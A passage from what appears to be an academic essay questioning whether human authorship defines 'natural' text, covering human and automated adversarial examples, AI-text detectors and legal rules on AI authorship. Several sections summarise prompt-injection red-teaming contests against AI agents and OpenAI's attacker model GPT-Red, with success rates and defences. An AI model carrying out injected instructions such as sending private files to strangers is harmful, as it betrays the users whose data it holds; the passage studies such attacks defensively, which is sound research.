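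A language model could serve as a cheap panel, but then the result depends on which model the researcher picks. In *Frontier models need only one text*, five models judged which company's model had written each AI text. Two of them named Anthropic or OpenAI for nearly every text, while the other three recognised more of the companies.

The optimiser can also exploit any panel, human or not. Jeffrey Hancock, who studies deception, warned in an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that developers could tune AI language to match people's assumptions about what sounds human, until it seemed "more human than human". A panel test still suits a study of phishing, where the threat is text that fools its readers, but it can mislead a researcher who wants to know what users will type, because text can match readers' mistaken ideas about human writing without resembling anything people write.

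Finally, panels change as their members learn. One of Russell and colleagues' five experienced readers caught at least 86.7% of the AI articles in each of the first three batches, then 16.7% when the articles came from a newer model, and none when that model was instructed to sound human. Panels can also become more suspicious. An article from 2019 that used "crucial" and "testament" a lot would have raised no suspicion when it came out, but a panel in 2025 might well have flagged it. A researcher who uses a panel must therefore report its date along with its members and threshold. The identical-strings argument requires only that two identical copies get about the same verdict from the same panel at the same time, and they still should.

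## Adversarial text that people write by hand

People write adversarial text by hand, sometimes for prize money, so the authorship test counts at least some attacks as natural. Defenders of the test can reply that a person tries far fewer versions than a program does, which should make attacks by people rarer or weaker. This is mostly true of one person working alone, but much less true of a crowd or of anyone who can search through what other people have already written.

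### People and programs on the same film reviews

In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes and colleagues (2021) asked 43 crowdworkers to alter film reviews so that a classifier would mistake a positive review for a negative one, or the reverse. They gave programs the same task. The classifier was a version of RoBERTa, a small language model by today's standards, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

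Each participant worked on four reviews. They could replace single words but not add or delete any, and they had to preserve the meaning and grammar. After each change, the screen showed the classifier's new prediction. Colours also marked the words that influenced the classifier most. Technical problems spoiled two submissions, which left 170 reviews.

In one negative review, a participant changed "boggles the mind" to "amazes the mind" and "dullest" to "simplest". The classifier then labeled the review positive. Independent raters still found it very negative, with an average score of 1.4 on a scale from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive).

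The participants fooled the classifier on 48.8% of the reviews, while TextFooler, the word-swapping program from the previous section, fooled it on 99.4%. But a changed label is a mistake only if the review still means what it did before. If someone turns a bad review into a good one, the classifier is right to change its answer. According to the raters, only 58% of the participants' successes kept the original sentiment, compared with 93% of TextFooler's. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all reviews that fooled the classifier and also kept their sentiment:

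$$0.488 \times 0.58 \approx 0.28 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.994 \times 0.93 \approx 0.92.$$

The table repeats this calculation for the other three programs in the study. Its last column shows how many times, on average, each attacker queried the classifier to produce a success that kept the sentiment.

| Attacker | Fooled the classifier | Successes that kept the sentiment | Both (calculated) | Queries |
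| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 28% | 10.9 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 92% | 515 |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 82% | 140,956 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 35% | 293 |
| Genetic | 38.2% | 86% | 33% | 3,558 |

The calculated figures are approximate because the study left out 80 texts whose average rating fell exactly between positive and negative. People fooled the classifier more often than two of the programs did, but they came last when only texts that kept their original sentiment counted.

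People needed far fewer queries than the programs, but the figure of 10.9 is too low because it leaves out the queries used to colour the words. The software measures how much each word matters by running the classifier again without it, so a review of 100 words needs about 100 extra queries. Mozes and colleagues also warn that the comparison may be misleading, because nobody can ask a person to make thousands of attempts on one review. They didn't test how well the programs would do with only eleven queries.

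Other raters scored how natural the reviews were. Most comparisons between the participants' and the programs' changes showed no statistically significant difference. The exception was among failed attacks, where BAE's changes made the reviews sound less natural than the participants' did. The margins of error were wide, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. Still, the authorship test counts all of the participants' successes, about 83 reviews, as natural and all 169 of TextFooler's as unnatural.

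The participants' reviews also fit the definition of optimised text. They proposed changes, saw how each one affected the classifier and kept the ones that worked. People carried out this search, although a program scored the results. Text can therefore be human-written, adversarial and optimised.

### Adversarial NLI

Having to replace single words probably made the task harder for people. In a warm-up exercise, the same participants wrote misleading reviews from scratch and fooled the classifier 80% of the time. Writers in a much larger project had similar freedom.

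Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) collected statements that people had written to fool a model at natural language inference in *Adversarial NLI*. In this task, a model reads a short passage and decides whether a statement is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. A paid worker received a passage and one of these three answers, and had to write a statement for which that answer was right but the model would choose a different one. The worker saw the model's probabilities after each attempt and could try up to five times in the first round and ten in the later rounds, stopping once the model made a mistake.

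One passage explained that melee weapons are for hand-to-hand fighting, unlike weapons that act at a distance. A worker wrote, "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." The passage contradicts this, but the model labeled it correct.

Two other people checked each statement that had fooled the model. If both agreed with the writer's answer, the researchers counted the model's answer as a real mistake. If they disagreed with each other, a third person decided. The project ran for three rounds, with a stronger model each time, and produced 162,865 training examples and a test set of 3,200.

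The model disagreed with the writer on 18.54% of all examples, but the checkers confirmed a mistake in only about half of these cases, or 9.52% of all examples. Writers faced better models in later rounds. From the first round to the third, the rate of confirmed mistakes fell from 18.33% to 8.60%, and the average number of attempts per passage rose from 3.4 to 6.4.

These mistakes could be serious. A RoBERTa model trained on two standard collections of such statements scored 92.6% on one of them but 31.1% on the Adversarial NLI test set (random guessing would score about 33%). The authorship test counts the statements in both the standard collection and Adversarial NLI as natural. It is less clear how much the low score reveals about a model's general ability. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found that writing examples to fool stronger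 models made the examples harder, but drew no strong conclusion about whether such examples make good tests.

People have also fooled much newer models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public contest in which 464 participants produced 8,648 successful attacks.

### Does human authorship limit the search?

Defenders of the authorship test can accept all this and still argue that the test limits how hard anyone has searched. Suppose a fraction $p$ of the texts that someone might try would make a model fail. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $N$ attempts succeeds is

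$$1 - (1-p)^N.$$

Suppose the chance $p$ that an attempt finds a failure is one in 100,000. Someone who makes 11 attempts, about the average in the film-review study, has roughly a 0.01% chance of finding a failure. A program that makes a million attempts has a more than 99.99% chance. If people give up early, their attacks should reveal common faults and miss rare ones.

OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to attack its other models. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that GPT-Red found successful attacks in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026), OpenAI took these scenarios from a recreated version of the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe. Dylan Hunn, one of GPT-Red's creators, called the model "extremely persistent" in MIT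 Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026). The gap is large, but its exact size warrants some caution because OpenAI was testing its own model.

However, the number of attempts depends on time, money and rules, not on whether the author is human. Workers on Adversarial NLI stopped after ten attempts because the researchers told them to. The participants in the contest made about 272,000 attempts, or 500 to 600 for each combination of model and scenario. TextFooler averaged 515 queries for each success that kept the sentiment. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a larger contest in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, or around 900 each.

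These totals probably exaggerate how many different ideas people tried. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a large collection of attacks may contain the same attack many times. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates but kept texts that differed only slightly. A thousand small variations on one idea are much less likely to find a rare fault than a thousand independent attempts, so the formula above would overstate the attackers' chances. Even so, a defence can't rely on people giving up after ten attempts if they will make hundreds for a prize.

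### Selecting from what people have already written

An attacker may not need anyone to write adversarial text, because text that a program picks from an archive of human writing also passes the authorship test. For example, the program could search a million sentences that people wrote for ordinary reasons and keep the one with the strongest effect on a model.

Researchers can measure this kind of selection in bits. Keeping the best half of a set applies one bit of selection, keeping the best quarter applies two, and keeping the single best of $N$ items applies $\log_2 N$. For a million sentences,

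$$\log_2 1{,}000{,}000 \approx 19.9,$$

or about 20 bits. A program that composed a million sentences independently and kept the best would also apply about 20 bits. The authorship test accepts the result in one case and rejects it in the other, although the amount of selection is the same. The test looks at how someone produced each sentence, whereas the optimisation happens when the program chooses between them.

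Adversarial NLI shows how much selecting from human-written examples can change a result. In the first round, the model made confirmed mistakes on 18.33% of the examples. The researchers built the test set only from confirmed mistakes, so the same model scored zero on it.

The contest gives a less extreme example. About one attempt in 31 succeeded, so keeping only the successes applies about five bits of selection. Dziemian and colleagues tried each of 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Against the most resistant model, 0.5% of all attempts succeeded, compared with 2.5% of the selected attacks. Against the least resistant model, the rate rose from 8.5% to 45%. Part of the rise is expected because some of the selected attacks had already worked on the same model.

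Defenders of the test can still correctly reply that requiring a human author rules out most of what an optimiser could produce. The size of a collection of existing text limits how many bits of selection it allows, and even a quadrillion human-written sentences would allow only about 50. A program that composes a string of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can choose from about $2^{156}$ strings, almost none of which occur in anything that people have written. In *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, CAISI, a US government centre that helped analyse the contest, mentions the "enormous space of possible natural language attacks", and the space is larger still if it includes gibberish.

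But this limit is much weaker than the original claim that people try only a few versions. An attacker needs only one text that works, and 20 bits of selection may be enough to find it. People who see a model's responses can also improve on their earlier attempts, as the film-review participants did, so they aren't restricted to texts already in an archive.

### People who copy a program's result

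A person can also use a program to search for adversarial text and then type out the result. If typing counts as writing, every string that an optimiser can find passes the authorship test. If only composing counts, someone has to establish that the typist didn't compose the text, and the attacker has a good reason to lie.

Attackers often combine their own work with a program's. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) examined how people attempted a set of security challenges. Only 3–5% of the users automated any of their attempts, but automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for manual ones. The users who automated may also have been more skilled, which could explain part of the gap. In 187 of the 347 cases that involved automation, the user had also worked by hand. A large count of contest entries may therefore include some that programs wrote in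 whole or in part.

A user might run a program overnight, read its best results, and write a new version in the morning. The user would have composed the final wording, but the program would have done most of the search. To limit search effort, the test would have to cover the ideas the writer started from as well as the words. Even then, the film-review study would be a borderline case, because a program showed the participants which words mattered most.

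### Text that a person wrote in order to communicate

A defender might revise the test so that text is natural if a person wrote it *to communicate*. This excludes gibberish that someone copies out to break a model. It also seems to exclude the altered film reviews, since the participants were trying to fool a classifier and had no opinion of the film to share.

Adversarial NLI is harder to classify. The workers who wrote its statements wanted to fool a model, but they earned a bonus only if other people confirmed their answer, so the statements also had to make sense to human readers. Whether they wrote "to communicate" depends on whether we count the aim of fooling the model or the aim of making sense to people.

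The repaired test also depends on the writer's intent. A student who had misunderstood the passage could sincerely write the same sentence about melee weapons that the worker wrote. The original test already required facts about a text's history that a reader may not have, and even a complete record of the typing might not reveal what the writer intended.

The repair also doesn't exclude persuasive attacks. Someone who writes a fraudulent email asking for a bank transfer is trying to communicate, and so is someone who asks a chatbot in plain language to break its rules. Requiring the intended reader to be a person would exclude the request to the chatbot, but it would also make every ordinary chatbot request unnatural, even one for a soup recipe. Requiring honesty instead would exclude the fraud, along with a child's false excuse for missing school, which is surely natural text.

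The repair doesn't solve the selection problem either. All million sentences in the earlier example could be sincere messages to friends. The repaired test depends only on the writers' intentions, so a sentence picked from them would pass even though the person who picked it wanted to break a model.

### Judging text by its effect

A defence can avoid these questions if it classifies texts by their effect on the model. If a message makes an assistant send private files to a stranger, the owner of those files needs protection whether a person typed the message, a program composed it, or someone picked it out of an archive.

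The contest's targets were AI agents, which are models that can take actions such as sending messages or changing files. In 39 of the 41 scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action. A language model also judged the agent's final reply in most scenarios, but no one had to decide whether the attack looked natural. Dziemian and colleagues recommend limiting what an agent can do and keeping untrusted text from controlling its actions, neither of which depends on recognising the text's author.

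Developers can also train models this way. Help Net Security reports that the models defending against GPT-Red earn a reward when they both resist an attack and finish their original task. Without the second condition, a model could earn the reward by refusing to do anything.

For defence, judging text by its effect on the model is probably the better approach, but someone still has to decide which effects count as failures. That's easy when an agent deletes a file that it should have kept, but harder when a classifier changes its label, because people have to say what the text means. In the film-review study, 42% of the participants' successes had also changed the sentiment, so the new label may have been correct.

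A text's effect can also vary between runs. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same models, many didn't work again. A single harmless run therefore doesn't show that a text is safe, and a tester may need to estimate how often it causes harm.

Judging text by its effect also supports no conclusions about ordinary language. A linguist can't use it to learn which words people use, nor can a company use it to learn whether its customers are likely to send a harmful message.

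Finally, the verdict depends on the model, which the authorship test was meant to avoid. A text that made last year's model fail may have no effect on this year's, which may instead fail on text that earlier models handled well. Gray Swan, which runs the contest, has therefore had to repeat it. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company held further rounds in early 2026 and then in April, June, July and August.

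## Text written partly by a person and partly by AI

The authorship test requires deciding whether a person wrote a text. This is easy for an abstract that a scientist typed in 2015, but harder if she drafts one today, has a chatbot tighten it, and then undoes half of the chatbot's changes. Even someone who watched the whole process might not know whether to count the abstract as written by a person.

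### Different rules for the same history

In Schnell's notation, someone who labels a text applies a rule g to its history Z to get a label Y, "human" or "AI":

$$Y = g(Z).$$

People can choose g in several ways. They could call a text AI-written if any words from a model remain in it, if most of its words came from a model, if a model wrote the first draft, or if a model supplied the main ideas. These rules concern different properties of the history, so they needn't agree. The table applies them to five ways of producing an essay, and "yes" means that the essay counts as AI-written. (Schnell discusses histories much like all of these except the translation.)

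| History | Any words from AI | Most words from AI | First draft from AI | Main ideas from AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A person writes the essay and an AI system corrects the grammar | Yes | No | No | No |
| An AI system supplies an outline and a person writes every sentence | No | No | No | Yes |
| A person supplies the argument, an AI system drafts the essay, and the person rebuilds every paragraph | Probably yes | Probably no | Yes | No |
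| A person and an AI system develop the essay in a long dialogue | Yes | Depends | Depends | Depends |
| A person writes the essay and an AI system translates it | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Apart from the dialogue, each history is AI-written under at least one rule and human-written under at least two. The dialogue is hard to classify because the person may accept one suggestion, reject the next and rewrite a third, so there is no clear first draft. The grammar correction is AI-written under the "any words" rule only if the system put in a word, since moving a comma leaves all the words the person's own.

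The measured share of AI writing can depend heavily on the rule used to define it. Suppose a school collects 1,000 essays. Students wrote 500 without AI, had AI correct the grammar in 300, worked from an AI outline for 100, heavily rewrote an AI draft for 60, and had AI translate their own text for 40. Even if every essay is judged correctly, the share of AI-written essays varies tenfold, from 40% if any AI words count to 10% if the source of the ideas counts, 6% if the first draft counts, and 4% if most of the words must come from AI.

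According to reports, more than 40% of posts on the blogging site Medium are probably AI-written. Saha and Feizi (2025) object in *Almost AI, Almost Human* that the detectors behind such figures may count posts that people wrote and then tidied up with AI.

Parts of a single document can also be written in different ways. Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) describe how they wrote *SnapJudge*, a paper about detecting AI text in mathematical writing. They drafted most of the main text themselves, had Claude models polish it and then revised it again. They wrote some passages in Chinese and had the models translate them. The models wrote most of the first draft of the appendix, which the researchers then revised. Labeling the whole paper "human" or "AI" requires a rule for classifying each part and a way of combining the results.

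Schnell also notes that the label may not settle the question someone cares about. A student can clearly be the author of an essay and still have used help that the school prohibits, while another can use a permitted grammar tool without breaking any rule. A detector may be very accurate at separating model-generated essays from essays that students wrote alone, but still be of little use to a teacher whose students mostly write with some help from AI.

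### How detectors treat AI-polished text

AI-polished text is written by a person and then edited by an AI system. To see how detectors classify it, Saha and Feizi took 300 human-written texts from before language models were in wide use, 50 from each of six kinds of writing. They had five models polish each text under eleven different instructions. Four instructions asked for extremely minor, minor, slightly major or major polishing, and the other seven asked the model to change a fixed share of the words, from 1% to 75%. Saha and Feizi discarded versions whose meaning had changed too much according to an automatic measure. The resulting collection, APT-Eval, contains 14,713 texts, including the originals.

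In one example of extremely minor polishing, GPT-4o edited an informal account of someone's week by adding some commas, capitalising "wednesday", changing "3:00am" to "3:00 AM" and making a few other small changes.

Saha and Feizi tested twelve detectors. Four were classifiers trained on examples, five used statistics such as perplexity, and three were commercial products. Each detector scores texts, so for each one they chose the cut-off that best separated the 300 originals from 300 AI-generated texts. With these cut-offs, most detectors wrongly flagged between 1% and 8% of the originals.

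Light polishing by AI made detectors much more likely to flag human-written texts as AI-generated. The detector GLTR flagged 6.83% of the originals, 26.85% of the texts after GPT-4o was told to change 1% of the words, and 40.87% after GPT-4o made extremely minor edits. When Llama 2, an older and smaller model, made the same kind of extremely minor edits, ZeroGPT flagged 32.31% of the texts, Pangram 42.56% and GPTZero 64.71%.

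Saha and Feizi count it as a false positive when a detector flags human writing that AI has lightly polished. That assumes a rule about how much AI wording makes a text AI-written. If any AI words are enough, the flag is usually right, but if most of the words must come from AI, it's wrong. The high rate of these flags therefore doesn't show on its own that the detectors made mistakes.

A better criticism is that the detectors often flagged lightly and heavily edited texts at similar rates. RoBERTa-large, one of the trained classifiers, flagged 47.69% of the texts with minor polishing and 51.98% of those with major polishing. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 10.07% of the texts after 1% edits and 9.59% after 75% edits. A detector like this can't enforce a limit on AI editing, wherever the limit is set.

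The results also depended on which model did the polishing. Across the detectors, texts with extremely minor edits by Llama 2 were flagged about 45% of the time, compared with 25–32% for the other models. Saha and Feizi worry that a student who uses an older model could be accused while a classmate who uses a newer one isn't. Part of the gap may exist because Llama 2 was probably worse at keeping edits small, so some of its "extremely minor" edits may have been larger than intended. If each model produced all eleven versions of all 300 texts, the check on meaning removed about 39% of Llama 2's versions and only about 2% of GPT-4o's.

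A similar study in Arabic found even larger effects. In *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text*, Almohaimeed, Almohaimeed and colleagues (2025) had ten models polish 400 articles from 2020 or earlier. Originality.AI, the best commercial detector in the study, classified 92% of the original articles as human-written. This fell to 12% after Mistral or Gemma 3 polished them with an instruction to change 10%. But the study kept almost every polished version, however far its meaning had drifted, so some of these edits may not have been slight.

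Commercial detectors have changed since these studies, so the old flag rates shouldn't be read as the error rates of current products. Huang and colleagues describe newer systems, including the latest version of Pangram, that mark which words came from AI or estimate how heavily AI edited a text.

### Giving polished text its own class

Huang and colleagues first built detectors with only two classes, human and AI. They made the cut-off so strict that only about one human passage in 20,000 would exceed it. The detectors still flagged roughly 17% to 42% of peer reviews that people had written and AI had polished. Some conferences allow such polishing, so these flags could lead to accusations against reviewers who followed the rules.

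They then trained detectors with a third class for AI-polished text. The human examples were passages from scientific papers submitted before ChatGPT's release. For the AI-generated examples, they gave a model a paper with one passage missing and had it write a replacement. For the polished examples, they had a model rewrite a human passage once to make it clearer and more fluent. One of the detectors, SnapJudge, works on an image of the page, because extracting the text from a PDF often damages the formulas.

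For each passage, the detector calculates a score for human writing, $z_H$, for AI-generated text, $z_G$, and for AI-polished text, $z_P$. It treats the passage as involving AI if

$$\ln\left(e^{z_G} + e^{z_P}\right) - z_H \ge \tau.$$

If the passage reaches this cut-off, the detector classifies it as AI-generated when $z_G - z_P \ge \gamma$ and as AI-polished otherwise. Huang and colleagues set $\tau$ so that only 0.005% of human passages would reach it, and $\gamma$ so that the detector would misclassify at most 0.1% of polished passages as AI-generated. The table shows how SnapJudge, with these thresholds, classified passages from papers that weren't in its training data.

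| Actual history | Classed as human | Classed as AI-polished | Classed as AI-generated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human prose | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| AI-polished prose | 29.3% | 70.6% | 0.1% |
| AI-generated prose | 12.3% | 4.2% | 83.5% |
| Human proofs | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| AI-polished proofs | 68.8% | 31.1% | 0.1% |
| AI-generated proofs | 15.9% | 4.5% | 79.5% |

SnapJudge almost never confused polished text with AI-generated text, but it classed more than two thirds of the polished proofs as human. On two sets of peer reviews from another research group, it classed at most 0.4% of the polished reviews as AI-generated, far fewer than the two-class detectors did. Adding a third class therefore helps protect people who polish their work with AI from being accused of generating it. However, SnapJudge still classed 55.4% of the polished reviews in the harder set as human.

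Huang and colleagues ran the three-class detectors that read text or LaTeX source on recent scientific papers. The researchers were surprised that, in any month, the detectors classed at most 1.1% of passages as AI-polished, compared with up to 31.1% as AI-generated. They suggest that scientists now usually ask AI systems for more than polishing.

The detectors' tendency to miss polishing can explain only part of this. The text-based detector detected AI involvement in 33.4% of APT-Eval's texts with major polishing. If it detected polishing in scientific papers at the same rate, a measured share of 1.1% would mean about 3.3% of passages were polished, still far below the AI-generated share. But it would probably miss grammar corrections more often than major edits. Real papers may also have been edited in ways that the training examples left out. A scientist might polish a paragraph five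 times and revise it in between, whereas the model rewrote each training passage once.

In their public demonstration, Huang and colleagues merged the polished class with the human class, so users see only two labels again. Polished text therefore counts as human-written. That is sensible for a conference that permits polishing, but it would be a bad rule for a linguist who wants to know how often people use the word "delve", because the polishing may have added the word.

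### Who supplied the ideas

A detector could instead try to identify the source of the ideas. Zou, Ansari and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough* for peer reviews, which are scientists' assessments of each other's papers. Even if a model writes every word of a review, the criticism comes from the reviewer if they found the flaw and asked the model to describe it politely, and from the model if they asked it to find a flaw.

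The researchers collected 12,660 reviews of 4,057 papers, mostly from conferences between 2017 and 2021, and had models produce three other kinds of review. For the first kind, a model paraphrased a human review. For the second, it expanded three to five criticisms copied from a human review. For the third, it wrote a review from the paper alone. GPT-4o then compared each sentence of the paraphrased and expanded reviews with the human source. It labelled the sentence's idea human if the source fully supported the point, hybrid if the source partly supported it, and AI if the source didn't support it.

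In the reviews that GPT-4o had itself paraphrased, it labelled 90.6% of the ideas human, although it had written all the sentences. Whether these reviews count as human-written therefore depends on whether the source of the words or the source of the ideas matters. GPT-4o labelled about 5.5% of the ideas AI, so it may have added some new points even when asked for a paraphrase. For the expanded reviews, the figures were 26.8% human, 68.8% hybrid and 4.5% AI.

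Zou and colleagues trained a detector to recover these labels from a sentence, the sentences around it and the paper under review. They measured its performance with F1, a score from 0 to 100 that accounts for both missed and wrong labels. The scores were between 92 and 94 for the three models that had generated reviews. They suspected that the detector was recognising writing style instead of the source of the ideas, so they had GPT-4o rewrite the AI-written sentences as short, plain statements. The scores fell to between 66 and 69.

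Some of the remaining performance may come from style, because Zou and colleagues left sentences from the original human reviews unchanged. The detector also relied heavily on the neighbouring sentences. In one analysis, on a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.96 when the ideas on both sides had the same kind of source, but 0.53 when they had different kinds. The detector could therefore easily miss one good criticism that a reviewer adds to an otherwise AI-written review.

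The ideas themselves may differ. GPT-4o classified 28.0% of the human ideas as drawing on knowledge from outside the paper, compared with 2.7% of the AI ideas. It classified 44.5% of the AI ideas as general enough to make without reading the paper, compared with 18.0% of the human ones. These figures depend on GPT-4o's judgement and describe reviews by a few models under particular instructions. A model with a search tool might use much more outside knowledge.

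Labelling text by who came up with its ideas avoids crediting a model with criticisms it only paraphrased from a human review. But the source of the ideas is often the wrong test of whether text is natural. When an AI translates a Kazakh essay into English, the ideas are still a person's, but the translation is not evidence of how people write English.

### Human authorship in US copyright law

US copyright law distinguishes between human and AI contributions to a work. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025), copyright covers a human author's original expression, even in a work that also includes AI-generated material, but it doesn't cover material generated entirely by AI. People who use AI to assist their work keep their protection. Prompts alone don't make someone an author, because with current technology they don't give enough control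 over the result. The Office expects to judge cases between these extremes one by one.

In 1965 Abraham Kaminstein, the head of the US Copyright Office, thought the crucial question about works made with computers was whether a person had conceived and executed the creative parts, with the computer "merely being an assisting instrument".

Earlier court cases about human helpers made a similar distinction. In one, the court held that a man who told a printer in detail how to rescale and print a collection of maps was the author, because the printer had only carried out his instructions without changing the substance of his work. In another, a court held that an organisation couldn't become a joint author of a sculpture just by commissioning it and giving the artist detailed suggestions. By this reasoning, the employee from the first section who asks a model for a message and retypes its answer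 probably isn't the author, because her request is like the organisation's suggestions and her typing is like the printer's work.

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, challenged the requirement for a human author in June 2022, when he sued the Copyright Office for refusing to register a picture that he said an AI program had made "autonomously" (Congressional Research Service, *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright Law*). A federal court ruled against him in August 2023, and an appeals court affirmed the decision in March 2025. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026 (SCOTUSblog, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*), without comment (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*).

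The Supreme Court's refusal to hear the case leaves the appeals court's decision in place, but it isn't a ruling on the question. The case also gives little guidance on mixed work. Thaler claimed no creative role in making the picture, so the trial court didn't have to decide how large a role would have been enough for copyright.

Copyright's human authorship rule exists to determine who gets exclusive rights and to encourage people to create. The first court to hear Thaler's case reasoned that only human authors need copyright as an incentive. Shira Perlmutter, director of the U.S. Copyright Office, argued in *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025) that protecting expression determined by a machine would undermine the constitutional goals of copyright.

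This purpose makes the rule a poor test of whether text is natural. Copyright protects expression, not ideas, so it gives little weight to who came up with the ideas. Skadden's *Copyright Office Publishes Report on Copyrightability of AI-Generated Materials* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that someone who gets ideas from AI and turns them into original expression can still get full protection. An essay that a person writes from an AI outline would normally qualify.

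Copyright also requires some creativity. The Copyright Office cites *Feist*, a 1991 case about telephone listings in which the Supreme Court held that effort alone isn't enough for copyright. An alphabetical list of names and numbers can be typed entirely by people and still get no protection, so a lack of copyright doesn't show that a machine wrote something.

Copyright can apply to part of a work. The US Copyright Office registered a comic book with text written by a person and images made by an image generator. The registration covered the text and the arrangement of the words and pictures, but not the generated images. This works well for deciding what other people may copy, but it doesn't classify the book as a whole.

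### The exceptions in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes different distinctions because it is meant to help people know when they're looking at artificial content. Article 50 places duties on providers, who supply AI systems, and deployers, who use them. Weil, Gotshal & Manges' *Code Of Practice On Transparency Of AI-Generated Content* (2026), another law firm's summary, describes these duties and their exceptions.

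Providers must ensure that AI-generated text carries a machine-readable mark, unless the AI system assists with standard editing or doesn't substantially alter the user's input. This exception clearly covers a grammar correction but not an essay generated from a short prompt. Translation is a less clear case because it replaces all the words while trying to keep the meaning.

Deployers must disclose that text is AI-generated or AI-manipulated if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. They are exempt if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. A draft code of practice from December 2025 suggested that publishers who rely on this exception should be able to name the reviewer and show that the review was more than a formality.

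Suppose a newspaper has a model write an article about a local election. An editor checks the facts, changes nothing, and publishes it under the newspaper's responsibility. The newspaper doesn't have to tell readers that AI wrote the article, but it would have to if it had published the same words automatically. In both cases, the model's provider must still mark the text in a machine-readable way.

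This exception makes sense if the aim is to ensure that someone answers for what the public reads. But the editor's review didn't change who chose the words, so a linguist who added every article without an AI notice to a collection of human writing would include this one. Because of the exception for editing, a researcher who treated all unmarked text as untouched by AI would also overlook text that AI had polished.

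### Keeping a record instead of a label

Some researchers think it's a mistake to force mixed text into two classes, and would instead record who did what. *Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels* (Germani and Spitale, 2026) gives the example of a newsroom that uses AI to transcribe interviews, summarise background documents and suggest headlines. Editors then choose among the suggestions, rewrite and check the facts. Readers couldn't tell from an "AI-generated" label which of these tasks the AI had done.

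Germani and Spitale also discuss *Hypnocracy*, a book that the Italian author Andrea Colamedici first published under the invented name Jianwei Xun. Colamedici later explained that he had mixed passages from ChatGPT and Claude into his own writing and edited them. He said it was impossible to say clearly who had written what. If he is right, even he can't correctly label many of the paragraphs as written by a person or not, but he can still describe how he worked.

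Schnell's paper describes how Schnell and GPT-5.6 Pro divided the work. Schnell chose the problem and the direction of the argument. GPT-5.6 Pro connected the question to statistical decision theory, proposed structures and generated parts of the early drafts. Schnell then corrected errors, rewrote most sections and took responsibility for the result. This description gives readers much more information than a label would, and they can decide what to call the text.

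The best argument for records is that they let people with different purposes apply different rules to the same text. If someone instead labels every text that contains any AI words as AI-written, a grammar correction and a full translation get the same label, and later readers can't recover the difference. A record of the answers to all four questions in the table at the start of this section preserves that difference. It also distinguishes the AI outline from the rebuilt draft, because each of these histories has a different pattern of answers.

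This would help everyone who now has to rely on someone else's rule. A conference could check whether a reviewer had asked a model for criticisms or only for better wording. A linguist could leave out AI translations but keep essays based on an AI outline. A company testing its chatbot on realistic messages could keep AI-polished ones, because customers send them.

Germani and Spitale also argue that, unless the output is fully automated, the person remains the author because the person sets the goal, judges the result and takes responsibility for it, while the AI system is a tool. This is harder to accept as a definition, because someone who requests an email, reads it and sends it has done all three without choosing any of the words. That person is responsible for the email, but using it in a study of how people write emails would be misleading.

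Keeping a record of AI help takes work and honesty. Germani and Spitale report that admitting to AI help can carry a stigma, which gives writers a reason to leave it out. Even honest writers may not remember which suggestions they accepted. Software can keep a more detailed history, but someone has to protect it from tampering. Few people would do any of this for a routine message.

### Degrees and cut-offs

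A record of how a text was written can be long, so people may want to summarise it as a degree of AI contribution. Saha and Feizi recommend tiered labels or probabilities instead of a yes-or-no verdict. A degree keeps more information, but anyone who builds a filter or a dataset still has to decide whether to keep each text.

Let $w(Z)$ be the share of a text's final words that came from AI, between 0 and 1. Someone who chooses a cut-off $t$ has the rule

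$$g_t(Z) = \begin{cases} \text{AI} & \text{if } w(Z) > t, \\ \text{human} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Setting $t = 0$ gives the rule that any AI words make a text AI-written, and setting $t = 0.5$ gives the rule that most of the words must come from AI. People who agree to measure degrees can therefore still disagree about which of these rules is right, but they are now disagreeing about the value of $t$.

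The cut-off for AI's share of the words can matter a great deal for mixed text. If AI supplied 2% of the words in a corrected essay, 30% in a rebuilt draft and 55% in an essay from a long dialogue, a cut-off of 10% keeps only the corrected essay. A cut-off of 40% also keeps the rebuilt draft, and one of 60% keeps all three, but the percentages alone don't determine which cut-off is right.

Choosing what to measure is just as difficult. A person's essay translated by AI scores highest on the share of words that came from AI, and an essay a person wrote from an AI outline scores lowest. Measuring the share of ideas instead reverses the order. Averaging the two shares would give both essays a middling score and hide the difference between them.

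Measures that researchers already use can also contain cut-offs of their own. Huang and colleagues estimate how heavily AI edited a text by comparing the original and the edited version. A program turns each version into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and then calculates the distance $c$ between the lists. The degree of editing is

$$d = \min\left(1, \max\left(0, \frac{c - 0.03}{0.12}\right)\right).$$

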